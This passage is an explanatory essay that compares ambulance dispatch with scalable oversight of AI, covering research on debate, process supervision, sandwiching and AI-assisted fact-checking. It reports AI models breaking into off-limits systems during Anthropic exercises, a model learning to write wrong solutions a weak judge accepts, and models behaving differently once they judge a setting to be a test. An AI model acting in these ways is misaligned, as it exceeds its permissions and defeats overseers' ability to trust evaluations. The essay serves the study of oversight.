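In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describe a more dangerous case. They examine the plan to have AI models do the research that makes later models safe. Part of that research is estimating whether the next model will covertly pursue aims of its own. Releasing the model to find out would be unsafe, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests and decide how much each one proves. Later experiments correct such judgements in most sciences, but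 here a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone noticed the error.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training can make the errors harder to find. If reviewers reward research that looks right to them, the model learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes are ones they miss.

They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If the studies are independent, all ten will clear it only about once in 1,000 times. But if they all depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the danger, all ten could clear it half the time. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the effect would be hard to measure because reviewers don't see these errors.

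Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how people, or a weaker AI model, can supervise a stronger model. Most proposals look for a substitute for the missing label.

### Checking the steps instead of the answer

One substitute is to judge each step of the work. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as training in which the trainer can see every step but learns only whether the final result was right. Under process supervision, each step also has a label showing whether it was valid. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an AI legal assistant that reaches a verdict in 12 steps. If the assistant misreads a law in step 3 and makes a second mistake in step 9 that cancels the first, the verdict is correct and only checking the steps will reveal the problem.

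Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) made the idea influential. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) credits their research with showing that step labels often reveal errors that final answers hide. But step labels are expensive and not always necessary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that in the 2022 work, reward models trained only on final results learned to approximate feedback on the steps.

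*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains when this should happen. If a bad step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, a model can't predict the answer well without keeping track of the steps. The effect is weaker when steps and answers are less closely connected, as in the pension forecast, where an unexpected recession can make a well-reasoned forecast wrong and a poorly reasoned one can be right by luck. Step labels would therefore be most useful there, but someone has to know which steps are valid. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some steps will themselves be judgements on which experts disagree.

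Dispatch centres already use a form of process supervision when they review whether a dispatcher asked the right questions. This review has the same limit, because the rules for what to ask can themselves be wrong.

### Tests with hidden answers

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether any method of supervision works. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) described a test called sandwiching, in which the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model without seeing the right answers, and the experts then judge how well they did.

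In the first experiment of this kind, people who could talk to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and suggested that some of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its supervisors know.

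Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model's answer was right exactly three times out of four. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made no difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

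Sometimes no single expert knows the right answer, but a specialist can rule out a wrong one. A heart doctor may not recognise a rare disease but can tell that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial labels. Suppose every question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model has chosen a wrong option, there is a one in three chance that the expert rules it out. So if experts contradict the model on 5% of the questions, its error rate is about 15%. This estimate of the error rate will be too low if experts tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, which the model would rarely choose.

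### Debate between models

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Instead of a label giving the correct answer, the judge gets objections from an opponent with a reason to look for flaws. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single consultant.

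*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants in the main debate group chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below chance. Random guessing would have been expected to raise its accuracy to 50%, and it finished less than eight points above that.

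The results were mixed when AI models were the judges. Without any beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters because people can't judge every answer a model produces in training, so a weaker model would have to do most of the judging.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate under those conditions. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. During this training, they used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

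When the judge saw only the proposed solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic who attacked each solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained a model on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which matters more because a company without the correct answers could not see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

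Debate alone did not make the judge reliable. In early runs the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to set a word limit. They could confirm the limit worked because they had the correct answers. Mathematics also suits debate, since one wrong step can settle the debate. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle a safety judgement that combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

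The gap in ability between judge and model also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of several methods in which debate did best, but every method became less successful as the supervised model grew stronger.

### AI help for the person checking

An AI assistant can also point out possible errors or find evidence for a human checker. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from real AI responses, which careful raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority vote of ordinary human raters judged 80.6% correctly. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the human vote replaced the AI's verdict on only the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when those raters could see the search results and quotations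 the AI had found.

Showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. Showing them only the evidence helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as they gained practice, so a company can't test such a tool once and assume it will keep helping.

The gain was much smaller on a broader range of tasks. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people to questions about subjects including specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. Combined human and AI answers were 69.3% accurate, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions people should check.

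### Where the comparison with dispatch holds

All these experiments needed questions that somebody could already answer, so their results may not predict how well people would supervise research that nobody can grade. Using ambulance patients to estimate how ill the diverted callers were has the same problem.

Selective labels also affect ordinary AI products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask the user to approve each risky command or leave the decision to an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among sessions flagged by the company's safety system, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. If the safety system misses a kind of harm that is more common with the automatic check, that check could compare less favourably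 than these figures suggest.

Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic shows that training on approval can go wrong in practice. Nobody has shown this for dispatch software that learns from silence. In both failures, the recorded results improve or stay steady while the real ones get worse, but the causes differ. The dispatch software in the earlier example goes wrong because no crew meets the patients it diverts. Kenton's judge examined every solution, but the model learned what the judge would miss.

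### Reruns, planted errors and models that notice a test

Supervisors of AI can sometimes see what a model would have done in different circumstances. Anthropic took the transcript of one break-in, restarted the model from chosen points and changed what it had just read. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of which systems were off limits came immediately before its next action, in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none when there was no reminder.

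Another model had stopped its attack unprompted after it identified the target as real. In most reruns it continued, so the good outcome may have been luck. A dispatch centre can rerun its software on an old call, but it can't observe how the patient would have fared after a different decision. Reruns of AI models have a similar limit when the consequences lie outside the computer. Anthropic had to simulate the other systems' responses, and it cautions that the reruns may not have been fully realistic.

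Errors are also easier to plant in an AI's work. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command, which could mean that the commands are harmless or that users have stopped reading them. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and changed one request in each session so that it appeared to ask for something clearly dangerous. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the automatic check the default, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

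A dispatch centre could plant errors too, by having actors phone in with scripted symptoms. Each test would occupy a dispatcher whom a real caller might need, so the centre could run far fewer. Neither kind of test covers mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

Language models are also harder to supervise because they may respond to signs that someone is watching, whereas a dispatch model gives the same call the same score whether or not an auditor will look at it. In Anthropic's investigation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. When the company recreated the exercise as a simulation, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the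 setting was fake. The setting was in fact fake, so the test can't show how they would behave in a real one.

Auditors can reduce this problem by picking finished work at random, since the model then can't predict which tasks they will read. Random selection doesn't help with tests before a model's release, because somebody has to stage them.

### Whether the comparison is worth making

Dispatch may have little to teach AI researchers, who already know that unchecked work can contain errors. The research on selective labels grew out of bail decisions, not ambulance calls. Errors are also easier to find in dispatch, because a diverted caller's diagnosis is often in a hospital file and somebody only has to match it to the call, while the right answer to a new research question isn't on file anywhere.

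This objection is mostly right for answers that nobody can grade. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a panel of experts estimating whether a patient could have survived, and nobody can check those estimates either.

This argument is less convincing for actions that nobody reviews, because the information often exists or would be easy to collect. Seattle and Anthropic did not need a new theory of supervision to discover what had happened. Seattle stopped tracking how long patients waited for ambulances that nurses had ordered, and Anthropic had complete transcripts of the break-ins for months before it searched them.

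A practical remedy is an independent record like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest registry. For an AI exercise that is supposed to be offline, this could be a log of every outside connection. The log would include a connection even if the model had written in its own notes that the internet was a simulation.
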